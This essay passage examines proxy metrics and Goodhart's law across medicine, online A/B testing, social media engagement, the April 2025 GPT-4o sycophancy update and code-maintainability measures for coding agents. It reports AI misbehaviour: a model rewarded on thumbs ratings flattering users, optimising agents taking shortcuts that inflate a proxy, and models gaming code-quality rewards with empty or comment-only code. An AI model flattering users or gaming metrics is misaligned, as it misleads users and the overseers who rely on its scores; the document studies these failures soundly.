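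Before the trial, the evidence for this surrogate looked strong. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, and the drugs had already reduced extra beats in everyone who entered the comparison. If Prentice's criterion had held, and fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk, the drugs would have saved lives. They must therefore have affected survival in some way that a count of extra beats did not capture. When a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

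### The surrogate index

Online companies have a similar problem with time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to combine several early signals into one forecast of the long-term outcome. Their method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records the treatment and the early signals but ends before the long-term outcome is known. The second is a set of older records that contain the early signals and the long-term outcome but not the treatment. For the booking company, the experiment might be a two-week A/B test of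 a new page, and the records might cover customers from three years ago.

The method has three steps. The company first uses the old records to estimate the average long-term outcome for customers with given early signals *s* and given characteristics *x* from before the test:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

This prediction is the surrogate index. The company then calculates it for every customer in the A/B test. Finally, it compares the averages for the new page (*W* = 1) and the old one (*W* = 0):

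long-term effect = E[μ(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1] − E[μ(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0].

If the relationships are linear, this amounts to multiplying the page's effect on each early signal by that signal's coefficient in a regression on the old records, then adding the results. Each signal's weight comes from the data, so nobody has to judge whether a click matters more than a saved hotel.

The forecast is correct under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* requires that, among customers with the same characteristics, nothing related to the outcome influenced who saw the new page. Random assignment guarantees this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early signals together and to customers with the same characteristics. *Comparability* requires that the same signals and characteristics imply the same long-term outcome in the experiment as in the old records. This assumption might fail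 if a rival site has opened since those records were collected.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. The company cannot test it with these data, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. In their example, smaller school classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't fully capture, so an index built from test scores would miss that part of the benefit.

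With the bigger save button, an index that uses saved hotels as its only signal multiplies four extra saves by 0.375 and forecasts 1.5 more bookings per customer, when the true effect is zero. Including travel habits among the characteristics would fix this, provided that saves vary somewhat among people who travel equally often. The regression would then attribute the bookings to travel and give saves no weight. But the company would have to know how often its customers travel, including trips they book elsewhere. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to extend the method to cases where such a factor isn't recorded.

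Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California, with nine years of results from four locations. They set aside Riverside's long-term results, and the records of who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They then estimated the long-term effect in Riverside from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. Six quarters of data were enough to bring the estimate close to the nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the estimate from the nine-year data.

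An estimate from a surrogate index can be more precise than one that uses the real outcome, because the index excludes the effects of the many events in nine years that have nothing to do with the programme. That precision depends on the assumptions behind the index, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that its narrow confidence intervals don't account for possible bias in the index. The job-training case was also favourable because employment in the first six quarters is an early instance of the outcome itself, whereas saving a hotel is not an early instance of booking one.

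Evidence from online companies is mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. However, researchers at the music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements and compared its results with estimates from ordinary user data. Sigerson and colleagues recount that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. Many people at the workshop doubted that a media company could ever separate the effect of early engagement from the habits of people with plenty of free time.

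### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can avoid some of these assumptions by treating each past change as one observation, as in the table of four changes. The travel site Booking.com, for instance, runs more than 25,000 tests a year. If past changes that raised a proxy usually raised the long-term outcome too, that is better evidence for the proxy than any correlation across customers.

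The comparison is difficult because both effects contain noise, and the noise is correlated. If the group that sees the new page happens to include more keen travellers, it will save more hotels and also make more bookings, even if the page has no effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by taking data from old experiments and reshuffling which customers count as having received the change, so that no real effect remains. The estimated effects on the two metrics will still appear strongly related.

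*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with 1,500 simulated A/B tests. The true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise in the two metrics has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects therefore have a correlation of about 0.53, which makes a poor proxy look fairly good. The paper also studies real tests at a large recommendation service, where the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric.

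They solve this with a statistical model that estimates the noise within each experiment and removes its contribution from the variation between experiments. A simpler alternative is to split each experiment's customers at random into two halves, and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the long-term effect in the other. A chance cluster of keen travellers in one half then does not affect the result in the other.

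Tripuraneni and colleagues then define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a new experiment and the *true* effect on the long-term metric:

quality = ρ / √(1 + *N*/*V*).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric, *N* is the variance of the noise in the measured effect on the proxy, and *V* is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. A proxy can score badly because ρ is low or because one experiment is too small to measure the effect on the proxy precisely.

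The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose the booking company is choosing between repeat visits, with ρ = 0.9 and *N*/*V* = 8, and clicks, with ρ = 0.5 and *N*/*V* = 0.44. Repeat visits have a quality of 0.9/3, or 0.30, and clicks have a quality of 0.5/1.2, or 0.42, so clicks are the better choice. With ten times as many customers, the noise variance falls to a tenth, which raises the quality of repeat visits to 0.67 and that of clicks to 0.49.

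The same trade-off appeared in 307 real A/B tests. One metric gave a statistically significant result in about 6 per cent of the tests, and another did so in 37 per cent. Each metric also received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher for significant results in the same direction as the long-term metric and lower for results in the opposite direction. The first metric scored 0.61 and the second 0.22. A weighted blend of three metrics, with weights that varied with the size of the test, scored 0.67 and gave a significant result in 18 per cent of the tests.

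Even this blend had a quality of only 0.30. If effects are normally distributed and average zero, which Tripuraneni and colleagues consider approximately true of their data, the chance that a proxy points in the right direction is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. For a quality of 0.30, that is about 60 per cent, only modestly better than a coin toss, even though a large company selected the proxy with great care. Most of the errors probably involve changes with little effect either way, so they do little harm.

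The method also assumes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They found little evidence against it in their data, but say it will not suit every application.

### Likes at Spotify

Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at the music service Spotify, describes how Goodhart's law can undermine a proxy that worked well in past experiments. Spotify wants people to keep using the service, but retention takes months to measure. A team might therefore use the number of songs people like as an early sign, since someone who likes a song probably intends to hear it again.

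Likes become a worse proxy when the team enlarges the like button or adds an animation to draw attention to it. *When Proxy Metrics Break*, by Schultzberg, describes how an experiment with such changes seems clearly successful, with the proxy up 20 per cent, until the long-term data arrive and the metric the company cares about has barely moved. Likes had been informative because people gave them without prompting, and those produced by the redesigned button carried much less information.

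Schultzberg accepts that raising a proxy directly would work if the proxy caused the long-term outcome. Liking songs might have this effect, since it makes them easier to find again. But the effect could level off after a few hundred songs, or reverse if people return to a library full of music they don't much like. A company would need to know how the effect changes as the proxy rises, and companies rarely know this.

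Schultzberg advises designing changes for the listener's benefit and using the proxy only to check them. If a better recommendation system produces more likes, the increase probably reflects a real improvement. This advice is difficult to apply to the booking company's agent because it depends on the designer's intentions. A designer can choose to improve recommendations rather than enlarge a button, but the agent keeps or discards changes based only on the score. Schultzberg is an experienced practitioner, but his account includes no published data, so it shows how a proxy can fail but not how often.

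### Engagement

The most common proxy for user experience on social media is engagement, which includes clicking, replying, sharing and lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one.

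Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a tweet chosen by the algorithm higher than one from the chronological list about 52 per cent of the time. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations, and would rate the algorithm's choice higher about 45 per cent of the time. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

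Twitter's experiments found that the algorithm increases the time people spend on the service. A company that judged it by time spent would count it as a success, even though users said they liked the political content it gave them less. But the results do not show that engagement is worthless as a proxy, because users liked most of what the algorithm chose about as much as the alternative, and its choices conflicted with their stated preferences mainly on political content.

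Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets that each person rated most highly. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's list. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore a proxy too, and optimising it might leave them with a narrower view of politics. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might be able to avoid this.

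The experiment recorded opinions at a single moment. Some companies have followed users for longer, and Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the early effect and the later effect had opposite signs:

- Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking for a random group of users. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry advertisements had the biggest impact. After a month, most measures of activity were higher, with about 0.4 per cent more posts seen. After two years, these users were less active than others.
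- Facebook also cut back its notifications to the relevant ones. Time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group.
- The search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results. They put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like higher engagement, but gradually came back less often.

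In all four, lower-quality content or more interruptions raised activity before users had time to adjust. An optimiser that compares versions after two weeks would have kept the clickbait and the extra notifications.

### Approval and the GPT-4o update

Asking people whether they liked something avoids some of the problems with engagement, but people can approve of an answer that does not serve them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

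OpenAI's first post about what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with the model change over time. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

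The new signal was a reasonable choice on the available evidence, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the thumbs signal's contribution.

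Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. A/B tests with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and they were not testing for flattery. OpenAI followed the evaluations and A/B tests rather than the testers' impressions, and released the model.

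The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well on the test. The testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something the test didn't show.

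The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a pre-launch trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it was revising how it uses feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

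Long-term satisfaction would be a better target than a rating given seconds after an answer, but it takes time to measure, and that delay is why companies use proxies. A user who relies on a flattering chatbot might also remain satisfied for a long time. The promise to block releases on qualitative grounds is perhaps more useful, because it lets a company use a measure the model wasn't trained on to overrule one that may share the reward's faults.

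### How far past changes are a guide

A practical company might reply that these failures are exceptions, and that a proxy is good enough to use if it has usually agreed with the long-term results of many past changes.

There is considerable evidence that short-term effects rarely reverse in the long term. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95 per cent of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Most people at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that they are over-represented in publications because they make better stories. They also agreed that it is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-term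 version of the outcome itself, such as using visits this week as a proxy for visits this year.

This evidence comes mostly from changes that product teams expected to help users. Companies usually stop an experiment early if its effects are very large, so long-running experiments include few extreme results and few obviously harmful changes. Two months is also short compared with the two years over which Facebook followed its users. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

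A proxy tends to work only for the kind of change it was learned from. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that an index learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading if applied to changes in ranking. One participant gave an example. Suppose that, in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the team would have no reason to expect the usual improvement on day 60.

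Bad results for one treatment can also mislead when people apply them too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made this mistake when they extended CAST's findings from heart attack survivors to people with several other heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harmed these patients.

An automated optimiser is likely to look for new kinds of change, because these may raise the proxy most. Suppose the booking company's agent proposes 1,000 changes. Of these, 950 are ordinary changes, which affect the number of saved hotels by making the site better or worse, and 50 are shortcuts, such as saving a hotel automatically when a customer scrolls past it. The effects on saves are normally distributed around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary changes and 3 for the shortcuts. If the company checked a random sample of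 proposals, it would find that about 95 per cent were ordinary and conclude that the proxy was sound. But among the changes that raise saves by more than 3, we should expect about eight shortcuts and only one ordinary change.

A record of past agreement is therefore most reliable for the modest, familiar changes that matter least to the score. To learn about larger or unfamiliar changes, the company has to track some of the agent's changes with the largest gains for longer, especially any that raise the proxy in a new way. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are enough to check a proxy, though a company needs many more to build one. Schultzberg describes an easy way to run them. After a successful test, Spotify often releases the new version to 90 per cent of users and keeps the rest on the old one for several weeks, so it can compare what share of each group still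 uses the service.

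## Maintainability: tests, code metrics and reviewers' judgement

Maintainability, like customer loyalty, takes months to observe, because it depends on how much work later changes to the code take. If the booking company's agent writes code that assumes every price is in pounds, the assumption causes no extra work until the company opens a French site and an engineer spends two weeks finding all the places that need changing. Programmers call this deferred work *technical debt*. The agent decides overnight which changes to keep, so it needs a proxy it can calculate within minutes.

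### Tests and code metrics

The usual proxy is whether the code passes its tests. Benchmarks for coding agents typically use two groups of tests. One group fails before the change and should pass afterwards, which shows that the change does what was asked. The other passes beforehand and should still pass, which shows that nothing already tested has broken. Both groups check only what the code does today, so a 3,000-line function that is hard to follow may pass them all.

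Static metrics look at the code itself, without running it. Take a function that works out a refund, where `paid` is the amount the customer has paid:

```python
def refund(paid, cancelled, days_left):
    if paid:
        if cancelled:
            if days_left > 7:
                return paid
    return 0
```

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. In a simple function, it equals the number of decisions plus one, so here it is 4. *Cognitive complexity* also penalises nesting. The first `if` counts as 1, the second as 2 because it sits inside the first, and the third as 3, for a total of 6. An engineer could write the same function without nesting:

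```python
def refund(paid, cancelled, days_left):
    if not paid:
        return 0
    if not cancelled:
        return 0
    if days_left <= 7:
        return 0
    return paid
```

The function's cyclomatic complexity is still 4, its cognitive complexity has halved to 3, and its length has grown from six lines to eight. Whether this is an improvement therefore depends on the metric.

*Halstead volume* measures how much notation there is to read. It multiplies the total number of operators and operands by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. The line `total = nights * price + fee` has three operators and four operands, all different, so its volume is 7 × log₂ 7, or about 19.7. The *Maintainability Index* combines lines of code, complexity and the density of comments into one score.

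An agent can improve these metrics, such as function length, without making the code easier to change. Splitting `refund` into three functions with one `if` each would cut the average cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 2, but the next engineer would have to read three functions instead of one. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), which uses several of these metrics to assess code written by language models, acknowledges that they don't fully capture readability or structure.

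### What maintainers reject

Open-source maintainers decide which proposed changes, or *pull requests*, to accept, and they can notice problems that tests miss, such as code that ignores the project's conventions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a small comparison between tests and human review in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers had needed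 to do the whole task.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by five language models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues whose tests have faults. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know which pull requests came from people, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones.

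METR adjusted for noise in reviewers' decisions by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model's work by this 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent, for example, became 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment.

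The reported decimals overstate how precisely the gap is known. With only 47 human changes, the baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points, which is still well above zero. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rejected some pull requests for being verbose or breaking the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not solving the problem. Those last two problems are failures of behaviour rather than maintainability, and the tests should have caught them. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, and better code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

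METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human authors usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

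The study also suggests that acceptance has been rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weak. It is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the analysis includes only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Giving the code to another agent

A maintainer who accepts a pull request is predicting that the code will be easy to work with. Researchers can test that prediction more directly by having someone make the next change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a method that has agents make that change.

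The study started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, each based on a real project. For each task, the bodies of the relevant functions were deleted and an agent wrote new ones. The study kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human code. Everything else was the same, so apart from chance, any difference in success must come from the starting code.

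In 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), agents solved fewer tasks when building on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45 to 32 per cent, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often require changes to several files.

There were four exceptions. GPT-5 did better on agent code on two benchmarks, by 3.1 and 0.8 points. On FeatBench, which consists of requests for new features, MiniMax M2.5 did equally well on both kinds of code, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did 6.2 points better on agent code. The FeatBench comparison covered only 16 tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point difference is a single task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on the same benchmark is two tasks.

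To find out what made agent code harder to build on, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded when starting from either the human code or the agent code, but not both. In 65 per cent of these, it succeeded only from the human code. They fitted a logistic regression to see which features of the code predicted the version it succeeded from. Differences between the two versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of lines had no detectable effect.

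When the agent's version differed from the human one in how it checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise an even chance to about 65 per cent. On the booking site, the human code might raise an error when a booking has no date, while the agent's version returns an empty value. If the existing tests always supply a date, both versions pass, and the difference matters only when somebody later writes code that relies on the error.

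This mechanism is plausible, but an AI judge traced only 20.6 per cent of the failures it examined to such a difference, and the regression as a whole explained little of the variation. The results also don't prove that complexity is harmless. The confidence interval for cyclomatic complexity, 0.53 to 1.61, is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. The agents were also filling in functions whose names and inputs were already fixed, so they had little opportunity to design something badly.

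### Bugs or bad structure

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, suggest a simpler explanation. They assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

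Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 14 points when success also required the tests for earlier tasks to still pass, with rates of 33.6 per cent on the developers' code and 19.6 per cent on the agents' own.

Most of this came from existing bugs. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's own code was failing tests from an earlier task before the agent began the next one. Agents rarely repaired these bugs, and only 1.9 per cent of these cases ended with all the tests passing. When the code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

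Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from uncorrected failures, and that agent code is otherwise no harder for agents to build on. This is hard to reconcile with CodeThread, where agents usually did worse on agent code even though it also had to pass existing tests. Project size may explain part of the difference. The projects Pan and colleagues studied had a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical developer change affected 17 lines in one file. Bad structure might matter more in large projects, where CodeThread found its biggest drop. The models and tests also differed, so the two studies don't settle the question.

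An example from Pan and colleagues shows how code can pass its tests and still cause problems later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer recognised some names the library used. The developer had redefined those names for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added later relied on the same names, and eight of ten tests then failed in the agent's version.

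The agents in this study never saw the tests they were breaking. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them after each change. The booking company can do this with little effort, and doing so would catch many of the inherited failures, though not the kind in the scheduling library.

### Code that agents keep extending

Three changes may be too few for bad structure to start causing an agent problems. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program from scratch, then extends its own code at each later stage to meet a new specification. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files and later has to add support for five other languages, which is much harder if the first version assumed Python throughout.

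Orlanski and colleagues tracked two static metrics. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how far complexity has piled up in a few large functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose part of the booking site has one function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and nine functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 8, or 96, and each small one has a mass of 3 × 4, or 12. Erosion is therefore 96/204, or 47 per cent. If an agent splits the large function at an arbitrary point into two functions with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion falls to zero, but the code is no easier to understand and is probably harder.

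The agents in the study were not optimising these metrics, which makes the results more informative than if they had been. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of runs and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function of one program from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by adding nearly identical code for each new option.

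For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. These had an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53 per cent of the human projects. They report that agents' code degrades several times faster per step, but each agent step is a whole new feature, while each human step is a single commit that might change only a few lines. The verbosity comparison may also be somewhat unfair to agents, because the researchers designed the 137 patterns to detect the wasteful code that agents write.

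No model passed every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6 per cent of stages at the start of a problem, but at only 35.5 per cent at the end. Degraded code may have caused the fall, or the later stages may be harder. The experiment didn't have agents attempt the same later stages starting from well-structured code, so it can't separate the two explanations.

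### Whether better scores make later work easier

If these metrics are good proxies, improving them should make later changes easier. Orlanski and colleagues came close to testing this with a prompt that told agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code. With GPT-5.5, the prompt reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which the model passed all the tests fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. The average fall across the three models tested was 2.4 percentage points. The code started out cleaner but generally degraded at about the same rate as without the prompt, although GPT-5.4's code improved.

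An agent with cleaner code should have had an advantage in the later stages, but no advantage appeared in the overall success rate. The prompt may also have done harm that masked the benefit, for instance by discouraging checks that the hidden tests required.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, avoided this problem by changing the code and keeping the agent's instructions the same. They created two versions of each of six projects. Both versions behaved the same, but the messier one broke a static analyser's rules about 4 to 45 times as often per thousand lines. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

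The agent passed 91.3 per cent of the tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code, effectively no difference. But on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) and returned to files it had already edited 34 per cent less often. The token savings came mostly from tasks that involved several parts of a project. There were no savings on tasks that centred on one very complex function, because the clean-up had often spread the same logic across more functions.

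This is a small benefit for such a large improvement in the metric. The tasks may have been too easy to show a larger one, since the agent passed over 90 per cent of the tests either way. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser. They also chose the projects and wrote the tasks, so any bias would probably favour clean code.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports a similar link between a different static score and the number of tokens an agent needs to review a pull request. In its sample of 465 pull requests, higher token use was associated with large files that mixed unrelated functions. According to the paper, refactoring is likely to reduce token use only if it changes the code's structure as well as its score.

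Training on quality metrics optimises them harder than prompting does. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on a reward that included a code-quality score. The score improved, and the model's code was at least as correct as that of a model trained without the score. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a method in which an AI grader compares solutions that all pass the tests, and the better ones get more credit. Agents trained this way solved more tasks later in training and used fewer tokens, but these results do not show whether their code was easier to extend.

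A reward based only on quality can fail completely. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes models that learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments, which score well because they contain nothing to criticise. The review found no well-documented study that trained a model with a learned reward for readability or maintainability and then measured the result with independent instruments.

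### Cost, noise and gaming

The booking company can therefore judge maintainability from static metrics, from its engineers' opinions, or from how well an agent performs on the next task.

| Measure | Cost | Noise | How an agent might raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static metric | Seconds of computing | None, because the same code always gets the same score | Split functions at arbitrary points, or write less code than the task needs |
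| Reviewer's verdict | An engineer's time for every change | High; METR's maintainers rejected 32 per cent of human changes that projects had already merged | Write code that looks tidy and conventional but hides a fault |
| Follow-up task | At least one more agent run for each version, and tests for the task | High for any single task | Prepare the code for the follow-up tasks it expects, at the expense of others |

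Only the first kind of gaming is well documented, because none of these studies trained an agent against reviewers or follow-up tasks. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task if it had touched the functions that task required. This suggests that an agent rewarded for success on follow-up tasks could learn to guess what those tasks will be. Follow-up tasks also measure how easy the code is for another agent to work with, which may not match how easy it is for a person. Patel and colleagues did not test people because they would have had to recruit many developers.

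The time each measure takes largely determines where the company can use it. If two engineers each spent an hour on all 600 of the agent's changes, the review would take 1,200 hours. Reviewing only the 40 changes that the agent kept would take 80 hours.

Once the tests exist, follow-up tasks need no engineers, but the company would need to run many tasks. On Pan and colleagues' stricter measure, the two starting points gave different outcomes in about a fifth of pairs. At that rate, it would take about 240 pairs to measure a difference with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, the average drop Pan and colleagues found. That is far too many for judging each change, but the company could run one set of tasks on the site before the night's work and again on the site with all 40 changes.

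## Combining several metrics

Any single measure of the booking site can mislead, but a change that games one measure may score badly on another. A *metric portfolio* is a set of metrics with different failure modes, meaning that they give undeserved credit in different ways. Manheim argues that a portfolio is harder to game because different metrics usually require different behaviour. He adds that an extra metric can help even if it tracks the goal less closely than the first. How much it helps depends on whether it shares the first metric's failure modes.

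### Five metrics or one

Suppose the company averages *k* metrics. Each equals the true value plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *k* variances plus *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, and averaging divides it by *k*², so the average has an error variance of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If five metrics each have an error variance of 1, the error variance of their average is 0.2 when the errors are independent and 0.84 when their correlation is 0.8. In the earlier example of 1,000 page designs, where the true values and errors were standard normal, the design with the highest average has an expected true value of 3.24 divided by the square root of one plus the average's error variance.

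| Metrics | Correlation of errors | Variance of average error | Winner's average true value | Amount by which the score overstates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 0.59 |

If all the metrics have the same error variance, averaging two with independent errors halves that variance, while averaging any number whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 can't reduce it by more than 20%. If an agent has sped up web pages by storing old prices, a second tool for timing pages adds almost nothing, since both tools will record fast pages. A count of complaints about wrong prices adds much more, even if it is noisy.

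Another way to express this is the effective number of metrics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 1.2 for five metrics (*k* = 5) with a correlation of 0.8 (*r* = 0.8). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates that panels of four automatic judges of language-model answers have an effective number of about 1.5. This estimate is uncertain because the paper measures the judges' errors against another learned judge. It proves that independent noise in this reference judge cannot be distinguished from an error that the whole panel shares.

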